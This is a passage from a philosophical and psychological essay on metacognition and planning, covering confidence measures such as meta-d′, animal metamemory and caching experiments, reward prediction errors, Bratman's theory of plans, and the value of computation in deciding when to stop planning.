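As in Nicholson and colleagues' experiment, *d′* measures how well Anna and Ben can tell the patterns apart. We assume that each pattern produces an impression of density, and that these impressions vary from trial to trial in a bell curve. *d′* is the distance between the average impressions of dense and sparse patterns, divided by the spread of the curve. To calculate it, we take the proportion of dense patterns that a person calls dense and the proportion of sparse patterns that she calls dense. We then use the function *z* to convert both to positions on a standard bell curve, and subtract the second from the first. For Anna and Ben, *d′* = *z*(0.8) − *z*(0.2) = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68.

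Now imagine an ideal observer who judges her confidence from exactly the same impression that she used to answer. She says "sure" whenever the impression is more than some distance *k* from the midpoint between dense and sparse. If Φ(*y*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *y*, and *x* is half of her *d′*, then:

- she says "sure" on Φ(*x* − *k*)/Φ(*x*) of her right answers;
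- she says "sure" on Φ(−*x* − *k*)/Φ(−*x*) of her wrong answers.

Anna's proportions are 0.625 and 0.25. They fit these formulas when *x* is about 0.80 and *k* about 0.82. Ben's are 0.59 and 0.40, which fit when *x* is about 0.40 and *k* about 0.69. Twice *x* is the meta-*d′*: the *d′* that an ideal observer would need in order to produce that person's pattern of confidence. (The formulas are this simple only because neither Anna nor Ben favours one answer over the other.)

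The M-ratio is meta-*d′* divided by *d′*. Anna's is close to 1, so her confidence reflects nearly all the information behind her answers. Ben's confidence is what we would expect from an ideal observer with eyesight about half as good as his. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if a person notices a slip just after answering. Researchers now calculate it for language models too.

The M-ratio does not show *how* a subject monitors. Anna's ratio would be the same whether she thought "I could be wrong about that one" or simply felt a hesitation.

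### Explanations from learning

Crystal no longer thinks that his rats showed metacognition. He changed his mind after J. David Smith and three colleagues published a simple model in 2008 that reproduces both of Hampton's patterns without any self-monitoring. In that model, the tendency to answer "short" is strongest for the shortest noises and fades as noises get longer, and the tendency to answer "long" does the reverse. The tendency to decline is weak but constant, because declining always brings a reward. On each trial, the animal makes whichever response is strongest at that moment. It therefore declines only when the noise is near the middle of the range, where both other tendencies are weak.

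The advantage on chosen tests also follows. Suppose that in 100 trials with a noise of 3.62 seconds, the hardest of the short ones, the noise sounds clearly short on 50, clearly long on 10 and intermediate on 40. A rat that must answer is right on the 50 clearly short trials and about half of the intermediate ones, or about 70 per cent overall. A rat that can decline skips the 40 intermediate trials and is right on 50 of the remaining 60, or 83 per cent. It does better because it skips the trials on which it would have made most of its mistakes, even though it responds only to how long the noise seemed.

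Le Pelley's 2012 model goes further and derives such tendencies from ordinary reward learning. Crystal reports that it reproduces the results from his own rats, Hampton's monkeys and several other experiments. With a fading memory in place of a noise, Smith's model also predicts that Hampton's monkeys would decline the test more often after delays they had never experienced, or when they had seen no image at all. Crystal argues that results these models can produce are not evidence for anything more, though he does not claim that either model describes how animals actually work.

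Supporters of animal metacognition disagree about how much the models explain. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argued that learned associations explain some important results poorly, even though Smith had helped devise the 2008 model. Immediate transfer to new tasks is the hardest result to explain as a habit tied to particular stimuli, but it is less of a problem for Smith's model, in which the tendency to decline does not depend on the stimulus. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, still finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys accurately monitor some of their memories.

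*Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) examines what the monkeys might be responding to by comparing two kinds of memory in six males. Working memory requires an animal to keep an item active throughout a delay, whereas familiarity arises only when the animal sees the item again. The monkeys could decline a test either before it began or while looking at the test images. Their judgements were accurate at both times and for both kinds of memory, but most accurate for familiarity when they could see the images. We would expect this if they were responding to the memory itself, since familiarity provides little information until the item reappears.

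The two sides agree about more than their language suggests. In Smith's model, a monkey declines because its memory trace is weak. Hampton (2019) says that some of the monkeys' metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states, and a weak memory trace is private. Crystal calls the same mechanism non-metacognitive. Experiments can establish whether monkeys respond to the strength of their own memories, but not whether that response should be called metacognition.

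### Whether a feeling of difficulty is about the mind

Peter Carruthers and Josef Perner would not call the animals' behaviour metacognition even if learning could not explain it. They think metacognition requires thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts of mental states. Carruthers, a philosopher, holds that people know their own thoughts by applying to themselves the faculty they use to interpret others, so a creature without that faculty could have no metacognition. He and J. Brendan Ritchie explain the animals' behaviour through emotion. When an action seems unlikely to succeed, the animal feels anxious about the action, not about its own beliefs, and prefers an alternative.

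Perner's version of the objection is simpler. An animal that declines a test may have judged only that the test is hard. This would explain why it can transfer its choices to new tasks, since any task can be hard. Judging a test to be hard need not involve thinking about one's own mind, even though how hard it is depends on the animal taking it. Whether a room is hot or a face attractive also depends on the person judging, but we don't normally take someone who says "this room is hot" to be reporting on his own mind.

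Langland-Hassan finds no direct answer to this in Proust's book. Proust's nearest reply is that an animal needs different information to assess its uncertainty about a choice than to make the choice. She proposes that the brain has two mechanisms. The first gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. The second uses the animal's past successes and failures to adjust how large that lead must be. If a monkey has often been wrong after answering on a narrow lead, the second mechanism makes it wait for a wider one.

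That looks like monitoring and control, but Langland-Hassan points out that we could equally describe the second mechanism as learning how hard a test has to be before it is no longer worth taking, in which case everything the animal represents is outside its mind. Proust also says that noetic feelings represent properties of the brain activity that carries a thought, not the thought's content, so she does not count them as metarepresentations. Langland-Hassan objects that her mechanisms are computational, so a system made of different material could contain them too, and it would be odd to say that they represent facts about neurons.

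The 2026 conference abstract *Submetacognition* suggests that animals and people can guide their actions flexibly by tracking their own behaviour, and rarely or never need to represent their own mental states. A monkey might notice its hand wavering between two pictures and take the safe option. This explanation is less plausible when the monkey must decide whether to take the safe option before it sees the pictures, because it has not yet begun to answer. It may still have been restless during the delay, though, and its choices alone can't rule that out.

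### Prediction errors as representations of representations

Nicholas Shea takes the opposite approach to Perner, arguing in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012) that some very simple processes already involve metarepresentation. When an animal learns from rewards, its brain compares the reward it expected, *V*, with the reward it received, *r*. The difference, δ = *r* − *V*, is the reward prediction error. The brain then adds a fraction α of that error to its expectation, so the new value is *V* + αδ. If a rat expects four pellets and gets six, δ is 2. With α at 0.1, it will expect 4.2 pellets next time.

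On Shea's account, the error signal is about the rat's expectation and indicates that it was too low. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* stresses that such a system is simple. It doesn't represent what causes what. It has only a single estimate of the reward for a given action, which the error signal indicates is inaccurate. If Shea is right, an animal can represent one of its own representations as wrong without having the concept of a representation.

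One can resist this by saying that the signal is about the food and indicates that there was more of it than usual. Langland-Hassan has a different worry, that if representing one's own states in this way is enough for metacognition, then metacognition occurs wherever one process in the brain regulates another. The brain constantly predicts and corrects the body's movements, so swatting flies and skipping rope would count as metacognition. Bogdan looked for the origins of self-understanding in these same processes, but he did not think they amounted to self-understanding.

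Shea's view also complicates the dispute about animals. Models of learning through reward usually rely on prediction errors, which on his view are metarepresentations. An explanation such as Le Pelley's, which is meant to avoid metacognition, would therefore contain many of them. The view has little consequence for planning. A basic chess program that never learns has no reward prediction errors, but it still compares the outcomes of its moves. Even if a planner does have such errors, they are not evidence that it understands its thoughts as thoughts.

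### What concepts of the mind would add

Langland-Hassan's position lies between Proust's and Perner's. He accepts that the animals may only be judging how hard a test is, but thinks this judgement is an essential part of human self-knowledge. Philosophers following Gareth Evans have suggested that people find out what they believe by looking at the world. To find out whether she believes the trains run on Sundays, the woman considers whether they do. If she concludes that they do, she can say that she believes it. But this method does not explain how she could find out that she has no opinion, since she could not learn that from any fact about the trains.

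According to Langland-Hassan, the feeling of difficulty fills this gap. When the woman finds it very hard to say how long the commute is, she can follow the rule that if a question is very hard, she should believe that she does not know the answer. A monkey can also find the question hard, but the woman can form this belief because she has the concept of knowing.

Proust considers such rules shallow and merely verbal. Langland-Hassan replies by asking what deeper self-knowledge would let a person do. Proust mentions refraining from impulsive actions and rejecting what conflicts with one's values. Langland-Hassan thinks both can happen without thoughts about thoughts, for instance if a strong desire overrides an impulse. He also knows of no non-verbal experiment that tests for deeper self-knowledge.

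Proust's own list of properties suggests a better answer, inferential promiscuity, which means that a thought can be combined with others to draw conclusions. Once the woman thinks "I don't know how long the commute is", she can conclude that her imagined weekday evenings in the new city are unreliable too, because they all assume that she gets home by six. A feeling of difficulty about the commute would lead her to check the timetable, but it would not by itself make her doubt those evenings. An experiment could test for this ability without words. An animal would first learn that it is bad at judging one thing, such as how long a noise lasts, and then have to choose between two courses of action, only one of which depended on judging it. If the animal avoided that course before trying it, its knowledge of its own weakness would have affected its planning.

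## Planning as search, and deciding when to stop

A planner may draw on knowledge of her own weaknesses, but planning in its simplest form uses only knowledge of the world.

Suppose the woman with two job offers has moved to the new city and wants the quickest way from her flat to the office. She can walk to the tram stop in 3 minutes or to the station in 10. From the tram stop, a bus gets to the office in 35 minutes and a tram gets to the station in 4. From the station, a train gets to the office in 15 minutes. A search program keeps a list of places she could reach, with the time it would take to get to each from her flat. At every step, it removes the place with the shortest time from the list and works out where she could go from there.

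| Step | Place removed | Reachable from there | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat, 0 min | Stop, 3; station, 10 | Stop, 3; station, 10 |
| 2 | Stop, 3 min | Office, 38; station, 7 | Station, 7; office, 38 |
| 3 | Station, 7 min | Office, 22 | Office, 22 |
| 4 | Office, 22 min | | |

The search ends when the office is the place with the shortest time, since any other route would have to go through a place that takes at least as long to reach. The plan is to walk to the stop, take the tram to the station and catch the train.

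Everything on the list stands for a place and a number of minutes. At step 2, the program corrects an earlier estimate by replacing 10 minutes to the station with 7. It does so by comparing the two times and keeping the shorter one, and nothing in it represents the first estimate as a mistake. The list also records how far the search has got, and this affects what the program does next. But that doesn't make the list a representation of the program's own thinking, just as a bookmark isn't a thought about reading because it affects where a reader starts.

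Search also works when actions have uncertain results. The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. Such a model includes the probability that an action in one state will lead to another. Psychologists look for this kind of planning with two-stage tasks. Suppose the left door leads to the red room 70 per cent of the time and to the blue room otherwise, while the right door does the reverse. A player goes left, lands in the blue room and wins a prize there. If she repeats whichever action won a prize, she will go left again. If she uses a model, she will go right, because the right door usually leads to the blue room. Working this out requires her to think about doors, rooms and prizes, but not about her own thoughts.

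### Plans that are already settled

The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "plan" for something that comes after a choice. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of still-incomplete plans that organise what a person later does and thinks. Once the woman has decided to take the job, she stops comparing the two offers and starts to wonder where to live.

Bratman explains the usefulness of such plans by the fact that thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine her assumptions. They sketched an architecture, for people or robots, in which plans reduce the amount of thinking still to be done. Imagine that the woman plans to view a flat at two o'clock on Saturday:

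- Her plan sets her a problem, how to get there by two, and one part of the architecture proposes ways of solving it.
- A friend suggests a film at two. A filter compares this with her existing plans and discards it, so she never weighs the film against the flat.
- Another friend suggests a walk at ten. This passes the filter, and she considers whether to go.
- A landlord offers her a better flat at half the rent, but she can only see it at two. The filter would discard this too, but a second mechanism looks for opportunities and dangers important enough to reopen a plan. She now weighs the two viewings, and may still keep to the first.

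The filter saves time only if it takes much less time than deliberation. Bratman and his co-authors suggest it could just check whether two actions overlap in time and place. The second mechanism is harder to design. If it reacts to every surprise, the woman will reconsider constantly and her plans will save her no time, but if it reacts too rarely, she will miss the better flat. Both mechanisms could work with information about flats, films and times.

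*Plans, Planning, and Intention* uses search to criticise Bratman. If planning is simulation, and an agent uses simulation to work out what her options are worth, then planning is already a form of deliberation, and an intention cannot end deliberation before planning starts. The agent also chooses ends and means together, since each simulated outcome comes with the steps that lead to it. This describes the search for a route well, but it doesn't explain why a woman who chose a job on Sunday doesn't compare the offers again on Monday, when she could easily run the same simulation. Bratman's theory does explain this, so it seems better to recognise two activities than to reserve the word "planning" for one of them.

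Settled plans require representations. Schlosser argues this in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, against philosophers who hope to explain behaviour without them. Someone can plan to go on holiday in April to a place with beautiful beaches even if she has never taken such a holiday, so the plan is not a habit. It is also too vague to be a disposition to do anything in particular. Schlosser concludes that some state of the planner must represent her chosen goals and actions from the time she decides until she travels. These representations are first-order because they are about things like beaches and travel, not about her own thoughts.

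*Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman, 2000) lists three core features of adult human agency: people reflect on their motives, form plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as agents who persist through time. Listing these separately does not show that any of them could exist without the others, and Bratman says that a theory of action should explain how they are related. But his account of what plans do leaves room for a planner who never examines her motives, though she must fill in her plans, keep them consistent and resist reopening them.

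The third feature is harder to separate from planning. According to a review of Bratman's collection *Structures of Agency*, he holds that an intention for the future refers to the agent who will carry it out. If so, a planner may need to represent herself. That is still less than metamentation, because she can represent herself as the person who will be at the flat on Saturday without representing any of her thoughts.

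Bratman's theory introduces thoughts about one's own mind through what he calls self-governing policies. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, describes these as higher-order policies that manage ordinary plans and desires. The woman would have one if she resolved that, when choosing jobs, she would give no weight to her wish to earn as much as her brother. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman also asks whether the norms of planning, such as consistency and stability, would survive a planner's reflection on them. That question makes sense only if following those norms differs from reflecting on them.

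### What a further thought is worth

The search for the office took four steps, but a search of a whole country's roads could take millions. Something must determine how far a search goes, and here the planner's own thinking becomes relevant. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action that has a cost and may have a benefit. The value of a computation *c* is

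VOC(*c*) = E[value of the best action after *c*] − value of the best action now − cost of *c*

where E means the average over the possible results of the computation, weighted by their probabilities. The formula assumes that the present estimates are right on average.

Suppose the woman has to drive to an appointment. Route A takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 or 45 minutes with equal chance, or 32.5 on average. If she must leave at once, she should take A. She could also spend 2 minutes checking B. Half the time she will find that B takes 20 minutes and choose it, and half the time she will find that it takes 45 and choose A. Her average drive will then be ½ × 20 + ½ × 30 = 25 minutes. The value of the check is therefore 30 − 25 − 2 = 3 minutes, and checking would be worthwhile as long as it took less than 5.

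A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. If route A took 15 minutes, the woman would be just as unsure about B, but she would have no reason to check it. If A takes 30 minutes, as before, and B takes 20 minutes with probability *p*, the check saves an average of 10*p* minutes when *p* is at most 0.6 and 15(1 − *p*) minutes when it is higher, not counting the time the check takes. She is most uncertain about B when *p* is 0.5, but the check saves the most time when *p* is 0.6, because the two routes then have the same expected time. A feeling of uncertainty is therefore an imperfect guide to whether further thinking is worthwhile.

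Judging computations one at a time can also mislead. Suppose that route C takes 10 minutes if two junctions are both clear and 60 minutes otherwise, and that each junction is clear half the time, independently of the other. Checking one junction takes 2 minutes. Even if it is clear, C will take 35 minutes on average, so the woman would take A whatever she found, and the check on its own is worth −2 minutes. But if she checks the second junction whenever the first is clear, she will find both clear, and take C, a quarter of the time. On average she then spends 25 minutes driving and 3 minutes checking, a total of 28 minutes compared with 30 for A.

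To allow for this, a planner would have to compare whole sequences of possible computations, which is usually harder than the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore made simplifying assumptions, such as valuing a computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. Programs can use approximations like this. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, describe part of a system called Protos that decided how much effort to put into a problem before acting. It based this decision on incomplete information about how well its own inference methods performed, and they applied it in a high-stakes medical domain.

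### How people and a trained network ration their search

People also have to choose which possibilities to consider. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) studied these choices in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*. Participants planned routes through a branching network in which each location would win or lose them money. The amounts were hidden, but before setting off, participants could click on locations to reveal them, at a cost per click. Each click stood for one step of planning, so the researchers could see which possibilities participants considered, in what order, and when they stopped.

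They calculated the best clicking strategy and compared it with simpler rules. One rule was best-first search, which always extends the path that looks most promising so far. This rule was nearly optimal in some environments but not in others, and people changed their strategies accordingly. No single simple rule fit people's clicks. The clicks were broadly consistent with the optimal strategy, though they departed from it in systematic ways.

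These results support the idea that people put effort into planning roughly when the benefit justifies it. They are weaker evidence about silent thought, because a click brings new information about the network, whereas imagining a route only works out the consequences of what the person already knows. They also don't show that participants calculated the value of a click, since people's behavior can fit a calculation they never performed.

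Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a system that learned to limit its planning without calculating any such value. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, they trained a neural network to navigate four-by-four grid mazes, where leaving one edge brought it back at the opposite one. The network had 20 simulated seconds to reach a hidden goal as many times as it could, earning a reward each time. After each reward, the researchers moved the network to a random square, and it had to find its way back to the goal.

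At every point, the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or pause to simulate, which took 120. In a simulation, the network generated a series of imagined moves based on its current tendencies. It then received as input those moves and whether they had led to the goal. It got no reward for simulating, so a pause could increase its reward only by leading to better moves later, and it used up time in which the network could have been moving.

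The network learned to pause more often when it was far from the goal. It became more likely to take the first move of a simulation that reached the goal, and less likely to take the first move of one that failed. People who solved the same mazes also tended to think for longer where the network was more likely to simulate. The simulations also had similarities with replay in rats, in which hippocampal cells that are active along a path fire again in sequence while the animal rests or pauses.

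People and the network could have matching thinking times without using the same mechanism, since any planner that spends time sensibly should pause longer before a long route. Still, the result shows that good timing can come from reward alone. The researchers adjusted the network's connections until pausing increased its reward, and they did not have to build in a description of the network's own thinking.

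### Whether stopping requires a thought about thinking

The simplest way for a planner to decide when to stop is to use a fixed limit. A chess program may look four moves ahead and then choose, however useful it would be to look a fifth move ahead. With such a limit, the program doesn't need to estimate how the search is going.

The maze network adjusts its effort to circumstances, but it is unclear which ones. It may pause because the goal is far away or because its own computation doesn't clearly favor any move. A test could place the network at two squares equally far from the goal, one of which it had just left successfully. If it paused less at that square, it would be responding to more than distance. Even then, it would show at most procedural metacognition, like the monkeys that decline tests when their memories are weak.

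A program that calculates the value of a computation is a more serious candidate for metarepresentation. To apply Russell and Wefald's formula, it must store its current estimates and a forecast of how they will change. In the case of traffic on route B, the forecast is arguably only about the road. This is less plausible if the woman has all the relevant figures and just hasn't added them up. Adding them will tell her nothing new about the road, and can help only because her rough estimate may differ from what her own figures imply. A program that predicts the size of this difference represents its estimate as possibly inaccurate, which comes close to metarepresentation in the strict sense.

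A program that uses a forecast to decide whether to continue searching may still fall well short of metamentation. Shea's prediction errors indicate that an estimate is wrong, but are used only to adjust it. Similarly, the program might use its forecast only to decide whether to continue, and be unable to conclude from it that another estimate based on the same figures is unreliable. If it could draw that conclusion, it would have some of the inferential freedom that Proust considers distinctive of metarepresentation.

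Some definitions exclude all these cases for another reason. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, distinguishes cognitive control, which regulates thinking to achieve goals in the outside world, from metacognitive control, which treats a mental state or process as an end in itself. By that standard, a driver who stops checking routes in order to arrive sooner exercises only cognitive control. The distinction is useful for describing meditation or attention training, but it obscures the question of whether a planner that manages its thinking has to represent that thinking.

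Conway-Smith's main theory is more helpful. He proposes that people often learn to manage their minds by following explicit instructions, which become automatic with practice. A student might tell herself to stop comparing flats once three in a row haven't changed her choice, and after some months she might stop without thinking about it. Her stopping would then work much like a learned signal, although it began as a thought about her own thinking. We therefore cannot tell from an adult's automatic control whether she needed metarepresentation to acquire it. The maze network shows only that such control can also arise without instructions.

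### Deciding how to decide

Calculating whether to check route B takes time too. If it takes 10 seconds, the woman might first consider whether those seconds are worth taking, and then whether that question is worth considering. If each decision had to wait for a decision about how to make it, she would never leave. This regress is an objection to the claim that planning must always begin with a plan for how to plan.

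The economist Barton Lipman gave a formal answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). His agent is unsure which option is best because it has not worked out all the consequences of what it knows. It can choose among computations, among ways of choosing computations, and so on without end. Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, a theorist can combine all these levels into one decision problem that already includes the choice of how to choose, so adding another level changes nothing. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, just as zero is a fixed point of halving because half of zero is zero.

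Lipman's result means that economists can coherently describe a limited agent as doing the best it can by its own standards, even though thinking takes time and effort at every level. It does not give the agent a way to find the fixed point, and an agent that worked through the levels one by one would never finish. Real planners must therefore start or stop some of their thinking without first deciding to. The woman might check the traffic out of habit before any long drive, or stop planning because she is impatient. The corresponding objection about reasons and desires applies to deliberation.

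Engineers face the regress whenever they build one mechanism to supervise another. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that such supervision is often worthwhile because adding a mechanism to monitor and correct a controller is simpler than designing a controller for every circumstance. A supervisor can have its own supervisor, and Sloman sees no limit to this in principle, though he says there will be one in practice. He also describes a design by Catriona Kennedy in which several monitors protect a computer system by checking it and one another. When one monitor detects a fault in another, it restores the original code. No monitor is at the top, so the design does not need an endless series, though an intruder who disabled all the monitors at once could still succeed.

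Sloman's architecture for a human-like mind has separate layers for reacting, for deliberating and for meta-management, his term for monitoring and controlling the system's other processes. The route search belongs to the deliberative layer. Meta-management might interrupt it, switch to another method or detect that no existing method is adequate. Sloman thinks that in people the higher layers develop over many years. Separating the layers gives a coherent account of how a mind could plan before it could manage its planning, and why it would plan better afterwards, though it does not prove that human brains are built this way.

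Sloman distinguishes trivial from non-trivial introspection. A program that checks one of its memory registers is introspecting only in the trivial sense, as is a search that counts its steps and halts at a thousand. Non-trivial introspection requires one part of the system to observe other parts while they run, and to describe what it finds in terms of representations, in a lasting form that it can use for many purposes. This requires what Sloman calls meta-semantic competence, which is in effect the capacity for metarepresentation. A route planner would show this competence if it recorded that its estimates for route B had been too low on rainy days, and used that record both to correct its estimates for B and to distrust estimates it had made in the same way for other routes.

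## Whether planning requires seeing imagined futures as imagined

The program found the quickest route to the office without having any thoughts about its own plan. Some philosophers and psychologists nevertheless argue that planners need such thoughts because they have beliefs, must distinguish goals from facts, or face more than one possible future.

### Davidson's argument from surprise

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. He was writing about thought in general, but his argument applies to any planner who has beliefs about what her actions will lead to:

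1. The planner believes that her actions will have certain outcomes.
2. A creature that has beliefs can be surprised to find that one of them is wrong.
3. To be surprised in this way is to realise that one believed something false.
4. Nobody can realise this without the concept of belief.

If the premises are true, every such planner can think about her beliefs as beliefs. Davidson's example is someone who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If he is surprised, he has noticed that things are not as he believed a moment ago, which is more than exchanging one belief for another. Davidson also held that only creatures with language have the concept of belief, so on his view dogs and babies have no beliefs.

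Premise 3 is the weakest. A dog might chase a cat to an oak, bark up at it, and then see the cat in the next tree. The dog may stop short because the cat is not where it expected, and run to the other tree. To do this, it has to compare what it sees with what it expected, but it need not think about its expectation. *The rise of the metamind* (Suddendorf, 1997) describes experiments in which babies of three to four months showed signs of surprise when a screen seemed to pass through the place where an object was hidden. Children do not pass tests of false belief until more than three years later.

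Davidson could reply that the dog and the babies are only startled, and that surprise in his sense involves more. But if having beliefs requires this richer kind of surprise, a planner may not need beliefs. The dog has an internal state that represents the cat's position, can be wrong about it and determines where the dog runs. A planner can use states like this to compare the outcomes of its actions, whether or not we call them beliefs.

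### Keeping suppositions apart from facts

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued in 2000 that planning creates a problem of storage:

1. A planner represents things that are not so, such as a goal she has not reached and steps she has not taken.
2. The simplest kind of mind uses whatever it has stored as fact.
3. In such a mind, goals and imagined steps would mix with facts and produce false conclusions.
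4. A planner must therefore store them with a marker that limits how she can use them, and a representation with such a marker is a metarepresentation.

Their example is a hunter who sees a monkey in a tree with a branch that reaches almost to the next tree. If he climbs the trunk, the monkey will escape along the branch, and if he comes across the branch, it will escape down the trunk. He supposes that the branch is gone, works out that the monkey would then be trapped, and decides to break the branch before he climbs. Until he has broken it, he must not treat "the branch is gone" as a fact, or he would start climbing too early. Afterwards he can remove the marker, because the supposition has come true.

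Psychologists call this separation decoupling. Alan Leslie used the idea to explain how a child can watch her mother pretend that a banana is a telephone without concluding that bananas are telephones. Cosmides and Tooby think the marker on a goal must also record whose goal it is and whether it still lies in the future. This marking sometimes fails, as when someone cannot remember whether she posted a letter or only meant to.

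The first three premises are plausible, but the end of premise 4 does not follow from them. A marker can restrict how a representation is used without being a thought about that representation. In the search for the office, the entry "office, 38" never led the program to infer that it had arrived, because the entry was on a list of places still to be explored. Cosmides and Tooby themselves say that they use "metarepresentation" in a relaxed sense. They also suggest that a goal may count as one's own because of where in the mind it is stored, with no explicit label. Suddendorf calls decoupled representations secondary and reserves "metarepresentation" for the strict sense. He dates the start of pretending to about eighteen months and the start of metarepresentation to about four years.

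Some uses of a marker come close to metarepresentation in the strict sense. Suppose the woman who moved for her new job has stored the claim that rents will fall in spring, marked as coming from a letting agent. If she learns that the agent exaggerates, she can go back and doubt everything else he told her. She is treating a stored claim as something that may be false because of its origin. Cosmides and Tooby think people discard such markers once a claim is well supported, which would explain why hardly anyone remembers who told them that apples are edible. But the hunter can plan to break the branch without using a marker in this way.

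### Preparing for futures that exclude one another

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf, Michael Corballis and Jonathan Redshaw make a narrower claim about mental time travel, their term for imagining oneself in the past or future. Suddendorf accepts that secondary representations are enough for simple planning. He cites a chimpanzee called Julia, who had to choose between two keys in transparent boxes. The right key gave her access to the right key in the next pair, and so on until she reached food. To choose correctly at the start, she had to work backwards from the food, which she managed over as many as five steps. Suddendorf thinks metarepresentation becomes necessary when a planner looks further ahead or provides for needs she does not yet have. He gives the example of a person who has just eaten, who may still be a danger to a zebra when a lion that has just eaten would not be.

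More recent versions of the argument concern uncertainty. Suppose the woman has applied for a flat and will not hear until the day she has to leave her old one. She books a van, and also asks a friend whether she could stay with her if the landlord refuses. This is contingency planning, which means preparing for outcomes of which only one can happen. According to the argument, it requires metarepresentation:

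1. A planner can prepare for both outcomes only if she sees that either may fail to happen.
2. To see this, she must see that her picture of each outcome may turn out to be false.
3. To see that a picture may be false is to represent it as a representation.

Schidelko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?*, explain the reasoning by comparing the two abilities. A child who understands false belief knows that another person's representation of the world may be wrong, and on this view a child who prepares for two futures likewise knows that her own prediction may be wrong.

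The objection is to premise 2. When the woman thinks that the landlord may accept or refuse her, she is thinking about the landlord and need not be thinking about her own predictions. Perner similarly argued that animals that decline a test may only be judging that the test is hard.

A planner can also find the right action by weighing outcomes. Suppose a grape is equally likely to fall from a left or a right opening. Covering one opening catches 0.5 grapes on average, while covering both catches 1. A search program given these probabilities will cover both openings without representing any of its own predictions as possibly false. Contingency planning therefore does not inherently involve metarepresentation. Animals and children might still need metarepresentation to plan this way, since nobody gives them the probabilities.

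Even defenders of the mental time travel argument leave part of it open. In *The recursive grammar of mental time travel*, Redshaw (2024) does not claim to know whether people must represent their present mind as representing a future one to be aware that a scene they are imagining lies in their own future. The dependence could also run the other way. *Mental time travel in animals* reports a proposal by Allman and Mareschal that understanding other minds requires mental time travel, because understanding them involves stepping outside the here and now.

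### Food for the morning and tools for later

Western scrub-jays hide food and return for it. In an experiment that Caroline Raby and colleagues published in 2007, jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, three mornings in each. One compartment always had breakfast and the other never did. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds pine nuts to store in either compartment, and the birds put more of them in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, the compartments had different breakfasts, and the jays tended to store each food in the compartment that didn't normally have it.

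Nobody had rewarded the jays for storing food in these places, so they had not simply learned to do it through reward. They might still have an inborn tendency to store a food wherever they have found it lacking. Other results are harder to reconcile with Suddendorf's claim about future needs. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* that members of the crow family store the food they will want later, even when they currently want something else.

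Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) tested five bonobos and five orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get a reward out of an apparatus. The apes could see the apparatus but not reach it, and they could take suitable or unsuitable tools. They then waited in another room for an hour before returning to use whatever they had brought. They took suitable tools and brought them back more often than expected by chance. Two of the apes also did this after waiting overnight.

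Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar behaviour in five ravens in 2017. The birds learned to open a box with a stone tool and to exchange a token for food. When later offered a choice of objects, with no box or trading partner present, they usually chose the tool or the token, even when they had to wait up to 17 hours to use it. They often preferred it to a small piece of food they could have at once.

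Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the ravens had repeatedly earned food with these objects during training. The birds might have chosen the objects because they had become attractive, without considering what would happen later. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated learners that attach value to objects that have led to food, and found that they made much the same choices as the ravens. For example, if a bird corrects a tenth of its prediction error after each use, the value it gives a tool that leads to food worth 10 will rise from 0 to 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8, in 20 uses. If it simply takes the most valuable object, it will then choose the tool over a scrap of food worth 3.

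This explanation does not easily apply to an experiment with New Caledonian crows by Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020). The crows saw an apparatus containing food, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. There were two kinds of apparatus, each requiring a different tool. The crows chose the tool they would need and ignored others that had been useful before. A general attraction to one tool could not produce this pattern, though a learned link between each apparatus and its tool might. Suddendorf and the jay researcher Nicola Clayton both co-wrote the paper. In *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) recommend more studies of this kind, designed jointly by researchers who disagree.

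Psychologists call such experiments spoon tests, after a story about a girl who dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. The editorial *The long and short of mental time travel* reports an argument by Scarf and colleagues that great apes would pass these tests if researchers judged them by the criteria used for children.

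The argument over spoon tests is about whether animals think of the future at all. Even if they do, the results are poor evidence for metarepresentation. A jay that imagined the next morning in full would be thinking about an empty compartment and its own hunger. It would have to keep that imagined hunger separate from how it felt in the evening, which is decoupling, but it could do that without thinking of its image as an image.

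### The forked tube

Redshaw and Suddendorf devised a test of contingency planning in 2016. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that it comes out of one of two openings. Putting a hand under each opening guarantees a catch, while covering only one works half the time. As Hope and colleagues summarise the results, four-year-olds immediately covered both openings and kept doing so, but two-year-olds and great apes prepared for only one.

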